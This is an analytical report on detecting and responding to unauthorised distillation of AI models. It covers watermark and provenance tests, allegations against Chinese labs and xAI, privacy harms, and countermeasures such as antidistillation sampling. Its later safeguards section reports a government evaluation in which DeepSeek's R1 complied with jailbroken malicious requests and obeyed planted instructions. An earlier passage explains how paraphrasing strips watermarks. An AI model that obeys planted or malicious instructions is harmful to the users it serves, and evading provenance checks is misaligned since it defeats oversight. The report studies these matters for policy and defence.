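| Open weights | 1% watermarked gives p below 10⁻³⁰ | 5% watermarked gives p below 10⁻⁵ |
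| Text only | 1% watermarked gives p below 10⁻¹⁰ | About 10% needed for p below 10⁻⁵ |

A provider that suspects a closed model and has lost track of the traffic among resellers is usually in the bottom right cell. In one open-weight test, a second round of fine-tuning on human-written text weakened the evidence from a p-value of 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still very strong evidence.

### Newer watermark tests

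Chang, Elsahar and colleagues at Meta (2026) have since developed a more sensitive test, described in *Watermark Basins*, for suspect models that they can only query. They use a small separate model to convert text into a gradient, the direction in which that model's parameters would have to change to make the text more likely. They compute gradients for the suspect's text and for new text that the teacher generates with the real watermark key and with each of 999 decoy keys. After removing the directions that ordinary models have in common, they check which key's gradient is closest to the suspect's. If the real key's gradient is the closest of the 1,000, the p-value is 0.001.

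They tried this on 1,200 small models they had distilled for mathematics. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the new test caught 79% of them when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. The text-only test by Sander and colleagues caught 29% and 1.3%, respectively. With SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, the new test caught at least 96% of distilled models at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

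Watermark detection has serious limits in realistic conditions. It did no better than chance when 10% or less of the training examples carried the watermark, and the detection rate passed 90% only once three-quarters of them carried it. A developer that combines outputs from several teachers with its own data could easily fall below that share. Students distilled on mathematics also showed almost no sign of the watermark when the researchers tested them on programming or chat, so an investigator has to guess which skill the developer copied.

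Students remained detectable after reinforcement learning. But in the setting where the test had caught all of them, it caught only 3% after further fine-tuning on unrelated reasoning examples. With access to the weights, the test by Sander and colleagues still caught 92% at the same false-alarm rate of 5%, but it used the students' actual training examples, which a provider may not be able to identify.

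Other researchers are designing marks for distillation. *TextSeal* (2026) reports that all three watermarks it tested passed reliably to students. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) use a stand-in for the student to choose the words most likely to leave a detectable trace after training. They report stronger detection than earlier methods in mathematics, dialogue and programming, with little loss of quality. A mark can pass to a student even when the teacher writes nothing for it to copy. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), the teacher only scored the student's answers, but the student still picked up recognisable habits in the form of its answers and how it solved problems. This method could apply to developers that use Claude as a grader, as Anthropic alleges Zhipu did.

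None of this can settle the existing accusations about Claude. Anthropic announced on 14 August, in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), that its future models would carry a version of SynthID and that it would add the watermark to older ones over the following months. But the campaigns in its September report had been measured by July. Anthropic introduced the watermark to comply with the EU's AI Act, and the announcement doesn't mention distillation. It says code generally carries less of the watermark than other text, because code often leaves no free choice of words. That is a drawback for detecting distillation, since coding was one of the main skills the Chinese companies allegedly wanted.

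### Whether paraphrasing removes the mark

A watermark consists of word choices, so rewriting the text can destroy it. Anthropic expects its mark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite. Rawat and colleagues say a developer can often weaken or remove an inherited watermark, citing a 2025 paper by Leyi Pan and others. That paper found that paraphrasing aimed at a particular watermark could remove it from the student completely.

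Tests that compare reasoning instead of looking for a watermark may hold up better against paraphrasing. Chen and Du trained students on the teacher's reasoning after either the teacher or a different model had paraphrased it. Paraphrasing weakened the evidence, more so when a different model did it, but the test still flagged every student at the 5% level. They used only 20 comparison models of each kind here, so the lowest possible p-value was about 0.048, barely under the threshold.

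Paraphrasing also makes attribution harder. If one model writes the answers and another rewrites them, Rawat and colleagues don't know which model their method would identify as the teacher. A negative result on any of these tests is therefore weak evidence of innocence, especially if the developer had reason to expect testing.

### How outputs can arrive innocently

A correct positive result can have an innocent explanation, because developers train on much of the web, which contains a lot of AI-written text. DeepSeek gave this explanation in its *Nature* paper on R1. It could plausibly explain why a base model occasionally calls itself ChatGPT. It would be a much less convincing explanation for a positive result from a text-only watermark test, since those tests generally need at least a tenth of the fine-tuning data to be watermarked.

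Public datasets could supply that much. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) describes a system that searches papers, code and dataset descriptions for links between a given model and the models and data behind it. For four well-documented models, it found 1,060 links that a second AI system confirmed against the sources. Some chains were eight steps long, and the developers hadn't known about several of the links.

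One of the four was DR Tulu, a research model from the Allen Institute for AI. According to the main text of its paper, OpenAI models generated its training data. An appendix also mentions data from ScholarQA, another of the institute's systems, whose code uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet by default. A provenance test might correctly find traces of Claude in DR Tulu, although its developers may never have queried Claude to train it.

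Two models can also resemble each other because both learned from a third. If R1 and the QwQ preview had both been trained on text from o1, each might look like the other's teacher. An investigator can test for this by including the third model among the candidates, but that doesn't work well when its reasoning is hidden, as o1's is. Rawat and colleagues point out that o1 might have influenced GPT-OSS even though it ranked low in their test.

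Release dates can rule out some explanations, and a developer's records can rule out more. A company that says it used a public dataset should be able to name the dataset and show when it downloaded it. If that dataset contains the teacher's outputs, that explains how they got into the training data. The company may still have broken the dataset's licence, but it didn't run a covert campaign to collect outputs from the provider.

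### Presence, intent and effect

Public accusations often combine three claims that need different evidence: that the teacher's outputs were in the student's training data, that the company took them deliberately, and that those outputs gave the student its abilities.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| The outputs were in the training data | A watermark, or a close match to one teacher after ruling out others | The model gives the teacher's name |
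| The company took them deliberately | Account records, requests to clean up reasoning traces, internal documents | Any provenance test alone |
| They gave the model its abilities | A comparison with the same model trained without them | A large number of exchanges, or a strong model |

A student model can carry detectable traces of a teacher's outputs without having gained much ability from them. In the study by Sander and colleagues, the watermark was unmistakable in a student trained entirely on marked text, but the student's average score on four tests was 15.7, the same as before training. Small gains on three of the tests were offset by a fall on the fourth, a programming test. On a fifth test, not included in the average, the student's score rose from 28.4 to 31.0. Rawat and colleagues could identify a teacher after 32 examples, far too few to explain the abilities of a leading model.

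Testing a finished model can also miss the collection or use of another model's outputs. Zhipu allegedly used Claude to filter training data. Filtering could improve a model considerably and leave hardly any of Claude's wording in it, so an ordinary text test might find nothing. A company can also deliberately collect millions of exchanges and then decide not to use them. Account records would prove the collection, but the finished model would contain no trace of the exchanges.

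### Whether distillation is the "core"

The joint advisory makes a strong version of the third claim, calling distillation "the core — not merely a supplement" of the six companies' development strategy (quoted in Caixin Global, 2026). The wording is ambiguous, because a company could put distillation at the centre of its strategy and still get most of its model's ability from elsewhere.

Several analysts agree with the agencies that distillation is important. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, concludes from Chinese academic and industry papers that distillation has become essential to the rise of Chinese models. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that using American models' responses at each stage of training brings faster and larger gains. The Chinese papers are good evidence that Chinese researchers use distillation widely, but not of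 what the companies would have achieved without it.

Controlled experiments give some idea of the size of the effect, but only for small models. Chang and colleagues and Rawat and colleagues both trained the same small Qwen model on reasoning by GPT-OSS-120B, using fewer than 2,000 examples, and tested it on two sets of mathematics problems:

| Researchers | School-level problems, before and after | Harder problems, before and after |
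|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | 48.5% → 77.2% | 33.8% → 47.9% |
| Rawat and colleagues | 75.8% → 79.2–79.9% | 39.8% → 51.0–53.4% |

On the easier problems, one group found a gain of 29 points and the other about 4, mainly because they disagreed about how good the model was to begin with. Much of the larger gain may come from the model learning to answer in the expected format. On the harder problems, both groups found gains of 11 to 14 points, a real improvement for so little data. A leading developer's model starts much higher, so it would probably gain less from the same examples, though the developer could also collect far more of them.

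For the leading models themselves, the public evidence is about timing. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, which the Special Competitive Studies Project, another Washington think tank, published in October 2026, compares American and Chinese models on an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. The approximate gap between the best models on each side was:

| Date | Gap in index points |
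|---|---|
| September 2023 | 26 |
| January 2025 | 3 |
| November 2025 | 9 |

In a later comparison in the same report, Claude Fable 5 is five points ahead of Kimi K3. SCSP is highly critical of the Chinese companies, but it says that "convergence does not establish causation" and that benchmarks can't separate the effect of distillation from China's own engineering progress.

The dates fit the agencies' claim poorly. Most of the narrowing took place before January 2025. By the advisory's dates, only DeepSeek's campaign had begun by then, and only recently. The gap then grew during 2025, while Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax were allegedly starting their campaigns. This doesn't show that distillation was useless, because the gap might have grown more without it, and earlier campaigns may have gone unnoticed. SCSP also read its values off a chart by eye. But if distillation were the main reason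 for China's progress, one would expect the gap to narrow as the campaigns grew. If Chinese releases took longer to appear after providers tightened their controls, that would be better evidence for the agencies' claim, though still indirect.

Just Security favours sanctions against the companies, but after the White House memo in April it wrote that the public record didn't show how central distillation was to any particular developer. The advisory has since listed teacher models and alleged purposes, but it doesn't compare any company's model with and without the distilled data. The companies could make that comparison, and the US government may have intelligence about it. On the public evidence, several companies found distillation useful enough to go to great trouble over it, but the claim that it was the core of their development is still only an assertion.

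## Applying the criteria to disputed cases

Testing a finished model cannot show whether its developer had permission or lied to get access, so judging a company requires combining several kinds of evidence. The seven cases below are one invented project, one admission in court and five sets of allegations that no court has examined.

A case counts as illicit distillation if the developer collected a model's outputs to train another model on them, lacked permission to do so, and either deceived the provider or knowingly relied on someone who did. The volume of outputs affects how serious a case is but doesn't decide whether it is illicit, because no threshold separates distillers from ordinary customers.

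| Case | Whose account | Permission | Deception of the provider | Volume | Intent to train another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A university group publishes a small model | Invented | Depends on the provider's terms | None | 50,000 exchanges | Yes |
| xAI trains on OpenAI's outputs | Elon Musk, under oath | Probably none | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| SenseTime buys transcripts | Anthropic | None from Anthropic | By others; SenseTime's knowledge is unclear | Not stated | Yes |
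| Moonshot and DeepSeek relay customers' requests | Anthropic | None | Proxy accounts | Over 23 million and over 12.1 million, from all methods | Yes, for the replies they kept |
| Xiaomi replays customers' sessions | Anthropic | None | More than 1,500 proxy accounts | Over 400,000 | Yes |
| MiniMax and Alibaba use Claude for engineering | NSA, CISA and FBI for MiniMax, Anthropic for Alibaba | None | False accounts at Alibaba; not stated for MiniMax | Not stated separately | Mostly no |
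| Moonshot distils gpt-oss-20b | NSA, CISA and FBI | Yes, by licence | None needed | Not stated | Yes |

If the accounts are accurate, the criteria give these verdicts:

| Case | Verdict | What decides it | Fact that would reverse it | Effect of dropping one criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University group | Legitimate, or a breach of contract | Deception | The group used false accounts to get around the terms | Without deception, illicit wherever the terms forbid the model |
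| xAI | Not shown to be illicit | Deception | xAI hid its identity from OpenAI | Without deception, illicit |
| SenseTime | Open | Deception | Proof of what SenseTime knew would settle it | Without deception, illicit |
| Moonshot and DeepSeek | Illicit | Intent | Neither company meant to train on the replies | None, but without intent the relaying alone would be enough |
| Xiaomi | Illicit | Intent | Xiaomi only compared Claude with its own model | None |
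| MiniMax and Alibaba | Unauthorised use, but mostly not distillation | Intent | Claude's replies went into the training data | Without intent, illicit if they used false accounts |
| gpt-oss-20b | Legitimate | Permission | Moonshot lied to get access to a hosted copy whose terms forbade training | None |

Dropping a criterion widens the definition, so a company that already meets all of them would still be covered. Adding a minimum volume would narrow the definition, and Xiaomi would benefit most because its alleged total is less than 0.3% of Alibaba's.

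### The university model

Suppose a university group pays for 50,000 replies under its own name, trains a small model on them and publishes the model with a paper that names the teacher. Alibaba allegedly collected that many exchanges in 24 minutes at its peak. But even a small dataset can teach a model a skill, so the group's openness is a better defence than the small scale of its project. The group may have broken its contract, depending on the provider's terms and on what it built, but a project run this openly deserves no harsher verdict than that.

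Publishing the 50,000 replies could harm the provider more than publishing the small model, because other developers could train models of any size on them without opening an account. A group that published the replies would still have deceived no one, though it might have broken a clause against helping others build a competitor.

The project would instead meet the definition of illicit distillation if the group bought its access from a reseller, knowing that the reseller used false accounts and that the provider's terms forbade building the model. Many academic authors in restricted countries seem to buy access from resellers. "Illicit" is a harsh label for researchers who paid for their data and published their methods.

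### American companies and xAI

The clearest admission of distillation in the dispute comes from an American, Elon Musk. When Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI, its lawyer, William Savitt, asked whether Musk's company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. According to WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI’s Models*, Musk replied that AI companies generally do this. Savitt took that as a yes, and Musk answered, "Partly."

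Musk had just defined distillation as using one AI model to train another, so his answer of "partly" is good evidence of xAI's purpose. xAI probably didn't have permission, because its Grok model competes with ChatGPT and OpenAI's terms forbid customers to train competing models. But "partly" could mean a large share of Grok's training data or a few small experiments, and the answer doesn't show whose accounts xAI used. The court had no need to find out, because the lawsuit is about OpenAI's move from a non-profit to a for-profit structure.

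If xAI used accounts in its own name, it probably broke a contract and did nothing worse. If its staff signed up under invented names to avoid notice, xAI did the kind of thing the Chinese companies are accused of. Both bills in Congress would treat the breach of contract alone as an attack, though officials couldn't penalise xAI for it because the company is American.

*Elon Musk testifies that xAI trained Grok on OpenAI models*, a news report on the testimony, recounts that tech workers had already widely assumed that American developers distil one another's models, which matches Musk's claim that everyone does it. Being common doesn't make the practice permitted, but it does make a simple breach of terms look less like evidence of unusual dishonesty, whether the company is American or Chinese.

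The admission also complicates provenance tests. The NSA, CISA and FBI list Grok 4 among DeepSeek's teachers and Grok Code Fast-1 among Moonshot's. If xAI trained those models partly on OpenAI's outputs, a model trained on Grok's outputs might show traces of OpenAI's models even if its developer had never queried them.

In July, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) accused many American companies of distilling Chinese models but named none of them. Even if the accusation is true, much of this distillation may have been legitimate, because many leading Chinese models are open-weight and DeepSeek permits distillation through its API. The ministry would have a stronger case if it could name an American company that had trained a rival model through Moonshot's or Z.ai's hosted services, whose terms forbid this. Its statement also mentions nearly 200 American start-ups that had asked Washington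 not to cut off access to Chinese open-source models. Their request is evidence that American companies use these models widely, but not that they distill them.

### SenseTime's purchased transcripts

According to Anthropic, SenseTime trained on other people's conversations with Claude, which it had bought from data vendors. These people had reached Claude through other companies' applications or routing services, which logged the conversations and sold them. Anthropic doesn't name the vendors or estimate how many exchanges SenseTime bought.

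SenseTime could reply that it never lied to Anthropic and made no promises about the transcripts. The verdict then depends on what SenseTime knew, as it does for someone who buys a stolen bicycle. A very low price would count against it, and a vendor's written assurance that the users had agreed to the sale would help it. An advance order, such as a request for 10,000 coding sessions with Claude, would be the most damaging evidence, because SenseTime would then have caused the collection as well as profited from it.

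A second allegation weakens SenseTime's position. Anthropic says SenseTime also used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. Since Anthropic doesn't sell access to Chinese companies, SenseTime must have had some unauthorised access of its own, and it probably knew that Anthropic would object. The software would also make it easy to prove what the transcripts were for, but it wouldn't show whether SenseTime knew how the vendors had got them.

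If MiniMax owns a reseller through a shell company, as Anthropic alleges, it couldn't claim ignorance in the same way. Because the reseller sells only American models, Anthropic infers that it exists to collect training data. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive. The reseller might sell only American models because its customers can't buy them elsewhere, and leaving out MiniMax's models would help hide its owner whatever its purpose. Records showing that the reseller passed conversations to MiniMax's training staff would be much stronger evidence.

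### Relayed requests at Moonshot and DeepSeek

Some people who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi or a DeepSeek model were getting answers from Claude, according to Anthropic. Anthropic says most of the relayed requests it detected from Moonshot went to Claude Opus, one of its most capable lines of models. DeepSeek allegedly chose whose requests to relay from among customers using its models in coding tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code, so that some people who had set up Claude Code to use DeepSeek instead of Claude still got Claude's answers.

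Relaying a request isn't distillation by itself, but it becomes part of a distillation campaign if the company keeps Claude's replies to train on. A company might relay requests only because it is short of computing power or wants its product to look better. It has then resold Claude without permission and misled its customers. Anthropic says that Moonshot saved at least some of the relayed exchanges and that both companies built systems to extract Claude's reasoning from the data they collected. If that is right, both meet all the criteria.

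Relaying may have supplied only a small part of Moonshot's data. Anthropic counted about 30,000 relayed requests a day over a ten-day period, compared with an average of 250,000 exchanges a day in the whole alleged campaign. If those ten days were typical, relayed requests made up about 12% of the total. Anthropic says Moonshot also used reasoning it had collected by other means. Proving that Moonshot relayed requests would therefore leave most of the alleged campaign unproved.

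Moonshot has denied a different accusation, the White House's claim that it distilled Claude Fable 5. In July it told a Chinese newspaper that Kimi K3's performance came from original improvements to the model's architecture, as Deutsche Welle's *美国警告制裁中国AI公司 北京反控美企蒸馏模型并威胁反制* (2026) reports. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that researchers also criticised the lack of evidence for the White House's claim. Anthropic's relaying allegation came about seven weeks later and mainly concerns Opus. Moonshot's denial and Anthropic's allegation could both be true, because Moonshot could have relayed requests to Claude and still owe most of K3's performance to its own engineering.

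### Replayed sessions at Xiaomi

According to Anthropic, Xiaomi saved customers' sessions with its own MiMo models and later sent them through Claude. The customers had already received their answers from MiMo, as they expected, and none were waiting for Claude's reply, so Xiaomi can't explain the requests as part of providing its service.

Xiaomi could say that it was evaluating its model, since comparing MiMo's answers with Claude's on real requests would be a sensible way to find weaknesses. That explanation fits some of what Anthropic describes, such as having Claude judge the quality of answers, but it doesn't fit the rest well. Xiaomi allegedly used Claude to reconstruct the software environments customers had worked in, to turn long conversations into cleaner examples, and to write both sides of new conversations between a developer and a model. A company needs none of that to compare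 two models, but all of it is useful for training one. The evidence of Xiaomi's intent is therefore more direct than the evidence against Moonshot, which at least had customers to serve.

### The harm to the companies' own customers

A company wrongs its customers if it sends their conversations to another company without telling them, whether or not anyone trains a model on the replies. If Moonshot had bought access openly and Anthropic had agreed in writing to the training, the distillation would have been legitimate, but Moonshot's customers would still have lost control of their data. A company that distils Claude using only prompts it wrote itself may wrong Anthropic, but it doesn't expose any customers' data.

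According to Anthropic, some of the data was highly sensitive. One Kimi user, whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, submitted surveillance data from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu to find out whether one person was behaving abnormally. An engineer at a large state-owned company revealed internal code and working login details from several Chinese companies. An IT worker using DeepSeek exposed login details for a Russian government database. The AI companies had no right to pass on their customers' data in secret, even if many readers will have little sympathy for some of those customers. The person under surveillance in Chengdu hadn't chosen to deal with either Moonshot or Anthropic.

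Xiaomi's replayed sessions contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users. Many of the sessions had come through routing services popular in the United States and Europe, though Anthropic found no sign of Americans' data in them.

Anthropic thinks these practices probably broke privacy laws and the companies' own terms. An investigator would first check what the customers had agreed to. European Union law requires companies to tell people which recipients, or at least what kinds of recipient, will get their personal data, and China's Personal Information Protection Law sets extra conditions for sending such data abroad. A clause that let Moonshot use outside suppliers might cover some relaying. Such a clause would be much less likely to cover secretly replacing Kimi with a competitor's model, or Xiaomi's replays, which had nothing to do with answering the customer.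 Anthropic says it doesn't know whether Moonshot notified its customers.

The Chinese government has taken the privacy allegations more seriously than the distillation ones. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) led with the alleged leak of Chinese users' data, and also reported that the commerce ministry rejected the US government's distillation charges as having no basis in fact or law. Later that month, The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported that China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, was investigating both companies.

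According to Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, the regulator summoned all seven companies that Anthropic had named, then focused on DeepSeek and Moonshot and questioned staff at both. As of 22 September, it had not decided on any penalty, and neither company had commented publicly. Alibaba isn't the focus, although its alleged campaign was more than six times the size of Moonshot's. That makes sense for an inquiry into data leaks, because Anthropic doesn't accuse Alibaba of forwarding its customers' conversations.

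The investigation could also provide the first independent check on Anthropic's account. The regulator can question the companies' staff and demand their server records, which no outsider has seen. If it found that customers' data had gone to Claude, it would confirm the relaying without taking a view on distillation. If it published evidence that the data had stayed in China, it would seriously damage Anthropic's allegation, although a Chinese regulator has its own reasons to prefer that result.

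### Claude as an engineering tool

The alleged engineering work includes internal programming, which the NSA, CISA and FBI attribute to MiniMax. Anthropic also alleges that Alibaba used Claude to create reinforcement-learning environments and research model architectures. Such engineering work could easily be mistaken for more distillation.

Asking Claude to repair a program that loads training data isn't distillation, because the student model isn't trained to match anything Claude wrote or judged. The same is true of asking for advice on architecture, however much time the help saves the developer.

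Reinforcement-learning environments are harder to classify, because Anthropic doesn't explain what Claude contributed to Alibaba's. Using Claude to write the software that runs the tasks would be ordinary engineering, but using it to write the tasks or score the student model's attempts would be distillation.

The engineering work was still unauthorised. Anthropic doesn't serve Chinese companies, and its commercial terms forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product, whether or not they train on its replies. Read literally, that clause could also apply to an American AI developer whose programmers use Claude Code while building a rival model. If the definition of illicit distillation left out the intent to train on the outputs, any such developer that hid its identity would also count as an illicit distiller. The two bills carry a similar risk because they cover "extracting"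 a model's capabilities for the purpose of "developing" another model. An official could argue that getting Claude to write training software does this, although most people would read "extracting" more narrowly.

Mixing the two kinds of use also makes the published totals less reliable. Anthropic describes its totals as the scale of distillation but doesn't say how it separated out the engineering requests. If it left many of them in, MiniMax and Alibaba collected less training data than the totals suggest.

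### An open-weight teacher

The NSA, CISA and FBI include gpt-oss-20b among the 18 models they list for Moonshot. OpenAI released this model in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, including for profit. The licence doesn't forbid training a competitor or limit use to approved countries. A short usage policy requires users to comply with the law. A company in Beijing therefore has the same permission to distil gpt-oss-20b as a company in California, regardless of its purpose or the number of exchanges.

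The licence imposes some conditions on anyone who redistributes the model or a derived work, such as including a copy of the licence. A student trained only on the model's replies probably isn't a derived work in this sense. Even if it were, leaving out the licence text would be a minor breach, nothing like a covert campaign.

Moonshot could have done something wrong if it used a copy of gpt-oss-20b hosted by another company. Cloud services that host the model may have their own rules about what customers do with its replies, and using a stolen access key would wrong the key's owner. The agencies don't say how Moonshot got access, but it would have had little reason to steal it, because the model is free to download and small enough to run on a good desktop computer.

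The agencies may have included gpt-oss-20b by mistake, or they may have listed every American model they believed Moonshot had trained on, with or without permission. Removing it from the list hardly weakens the case against Moonshot, because the other models are proprietary and their providers forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs. But anyone who uses the list as evidence of wrongdoing has to check each model's terms, because the list includes both open-weight and proprietary models without distinguishing them.

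## Choosing a response to fit the evidence

A company that secretly relays its customers' requests to Claude and a university group that breaks a contract term shouldn't face the same consequences. Possible responses range from asking a customer for identification to freezing a company's assets. The more harm a response would do to someone innocent, the stronger the evidence for it should be.

Decision theory has a simple rule for this. Let $p$ be the probability that a suspicion is correct, $B$ the good done by acting against a real distiller, and $C$ the harm done by acting against an innocent party. Acting does more good than harm on average when $pB > (1-p)C$, or equivalently:

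$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

If an identity check harms an innocent customer one-twentieth as much as it helps against a distiller, the provider should check any account with more than about a 5% chance of belonging to a distiller. A ban that does as much harm to an innocent customer as good against a distiller requires a probability above 50%. Sanctions that do 19 times as much harm as good require one above 95%. These ratios are invented, but they show how a classifier whose flags are right 15% of the time, as in the earlier example, can justify an identity check but not a ban. Even a mild measure needs stronger evidence if it achieves little, because a smaller $B$ raises the threshold. The same applies to a ban if the distiller can replace the account within hours.

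Stronger responses also require proof of different facts:

| Response | What the evidence has to show | Who bears the cost of a mistake | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | The account is unusual | An honest customer, briefly | Anthropic tightened checks on three types of account |
| Account ban | The account broke the provider's terms | A customer who loses the service | Anthropic, repeatedly |
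| Summarised or encrypted reasoning | Nothing about any particular customer | Everyone who wants to see the reasoning | Several providers |
| Altered replies | The account probably belongs to a distiller | A customer who unknowingly gets worse answers | Recommended in the joint advisory |
| Information sharing | A card, address or account is linked to a campaign | A customer whom several providers then suspect | Limited |
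| Public naming | A particular company ran the campaign | The company and its staff | Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government |
| Entity List | The company acts against US security or foreign policy | The company and its suppliers | Zhipu, in 2025, for other reasons |
| Blocking sanctions | The company meets the legal test for sanctions | The company, its customers and users of its models | Proposed in both bills |

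### What a provider can do alone

An identity check takes honest customers some time and requires them to give up some privacy. It is a poor fit for students, people without the accepted documents, and researchers with good reason not to say what they are working on. It does little to stop a reseller with a supply of other people's identities, but it makes each new account more expensive to open.

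A provider can justify a ban by showing only that the account broke its terms. It doesn't have to prove distillation or know which company is behind the account, so it can close a reseller's false accounts without finding out which customers were distilling. A wrong ban can stop a small company's product from working, and a business with a stolen API key may lose its service because of what the thief did. Providers can reduce this harm by letting customers appeal quickly to a person.

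Just Security calls private defences "triage" because new accounts quickly replace banned ones. That is fair for bans on their own, but a provider can also make each account less useful to a distiller by hiding its model's reasoning.

Many providers show customers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full trace. OpenAI's API can also return the reasoning in encrypted form. The customer's software sends the encrypted text back with its next request, so the model can continue from reasoning that the customer can't read. Providers don't have to suspect anyone to hide the reasoning, since they hide it from every customer. But an engineer then can't see where an answer went wrong, and safety researchers lose one of their main ways of studying how a model reaches its answers. The protection is also incomplete. Allouah and colleagues found that student models learned something even from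 summaries, and a distiller that uses the teacher as a grader doesn't need the teacher's reasoning.

### Deliberately altered replies

A provider can also change the replies themselves so that they are less useful for training. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend this in their joint advisory. The best-known method comes from Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*. They use a small stand-in for the unknown student, called the proxy, to estimate which tokens would do a student the most harm. The teacher then favours those tokens:

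$$P'(v \mid c) \propto P_T(v \mid c)\,e^{\lambda\Delta(v)}, \qquad \Delta(v) \approx \frac{\log P_{\phi+\epsilon g}(v \mid c) - \log P_{\phi}(v \mid c)}{\epsilon}$$

Here $P_T$ is the teacher's ordinary probability for token $v$ after the text $c$, $\phi$ stands for the proxy's parameters, and $g$ is the direction in which changing those parameters makes the proxy worse at a set of test problems. If a small step $\epsilon$ in that direction makes a token more likely, that token gets a high $\Delta$, because a student that learned to write it would tend to move in the same harmful direction. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the effect.

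Suppose the teacher is choosing between two tokens, and only the second would harm a student:

| Teacher's own probabilities | Mild setting ($\lambda\Delta = 0.5$) | Strong setting ($\lambda\Delta = 3$) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 48% and 52% | 7% and 93% |
| 99% and 1% | 98% and 2% | 83% and 17% |

At the mild setting, the method mostly changes the output where the teacher already gave two or more tokens similar probabilities. At the strong setting, a token the teacher would have written once in a hundred times appears about once in six. If that token is a mistake in a calculation, the customer may get a wrong answer.

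Savani and colleagues found this trade-off in their mathematics tests. Students trained on the altered traces did much worse than students trained on ordinary traces from an equally accurate teacher, even though the proxy and the student came from different model families. But the teacher also became less accurate as the researchers increased the method's strength. The method runs the proxy two extra times for every token, which adds little computation when the proxy is much smaller than the teacher. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* reports a better trade-off in its experiments, where having a model rewrite the traces weakened students without making the teacher's answers less accurate.

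A provider that alters everyone's replies to protect its model makes the service worse for all its customers. If it alters only suspects' replies, it does much more harm to the innocent customers among them. They may not notice, because a slightly worse answer looks like an ordinary mistake, and if they don't notice, they can't appeal. A hospital or an engineering firm could act on a deliberately worsened answer. A researcher testing the model would publish the wrong score, as happens when a reseller substitutes a cheaper model. Secretly altering replies should therefore require stronger evidence than a ban, although it looks milder. A provider could avoid most of the problem by altering only the reasoning trace, leaving the final answer alone, and saying in its terms that it does so.

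### Sharing information between competitors

Each provider sees only the part of a campaign that reaches its own models. If the same payment card appears at three providers, they could recognise the campaign sooner by comparing records. Members of the Frontier Model Forum share some information, but they share little about distillation because they are unsure what antitrust law allows, according to an April 2026 Bloomberg report cited by Just Security.

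Antitrust law restricts cooperation between competitors because they could use it to fix prices or agree on which customers to refuse. Courts usually judge an exchange of information by the "rule of reason", weighing its harm to competition against its benefits. According to an article in Just Security, narrow exchanges about fraudulent accounts and new techniques would probably pass this test, but cautious company lawyers will hold them back until the government gives clearer guidance. The article's author works for the Law Reform Institute, which has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for that guidance.

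There is a precedent in cybersecurity. The two agencies said in 2014 that antitrust law shouldn't be an obstacle to legitimate sharing of cyber-threat information, and Congress wrote that position into a 2015 law that was due to expire on 30 September 2026. On 23 July, Senators Banks and Schiff proposed a law to help AI companies work together against model theft and distillation, according to Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026).

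Sharing also spreads mistakes. If one provider wrongly bans a start-up and the others do the same, the start-up could lose access to every leading American model at once. Leading providers forbid customers to build competing models, so a joint list of banned customers could be used to shut out a legitimate rival. It would be safer for providers to share specific evidence, such as network addresses and coded card numbers, and for each to decide for itself how to treat the customer.

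The AI Cyber Defense Act, an October bill on federal guidance, would rely on voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among developers of open models. Voluntary standards can be issued without proving wrongdoing by any company, and they punish no one, so mistakes would be fairly easy to correct.

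### The harms said to justify stronger measures

Listing and sanctions go well beyond what a breach of contract normally deserves, so their supporters argue that distillation harms the public, partly because a distilled model keeps the teacher's abilities but loses its safeguards. Just Security warns that people could use such models for cyberattacks, influence campaigns or weapons development, especially if the developer publishes the weights. It also warns that the abilities could reach the Chinese military, citing research that found dozens of military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models.

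Some evidence on safeguards comes from outside the companies that say they were copied. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so it isn't neutral between the US and China, but it doesn't sell a competing model.

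These results show that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak, but not that distillation weakened them. DeepSeek may have put less effort into safety training. Distillation could plausibly contribute, because a student model trained mainly on a teacher's answers to coding questions would have few refusals in its training data. But its developer could still add safeguards afterwards, as the developer of any other model has to. If the developer publishes the weights, other people can remove those safeguards whether or not the model was distilled. Much of the danger therefore depends on what the developer does after distillation.

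The US government's position on safeguards is also awkward. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, points out that the Defense Department's 2026 strategy calls for models without usage limits that could restrict lawful military work. Maldonado considers training a lawfully licensed model to drop its restrictions "categorically different" from fraudulent extraction, and the two do differ in permission. But the strategy means that the government objects to who removes the safeguards and why, as well as to their removal.

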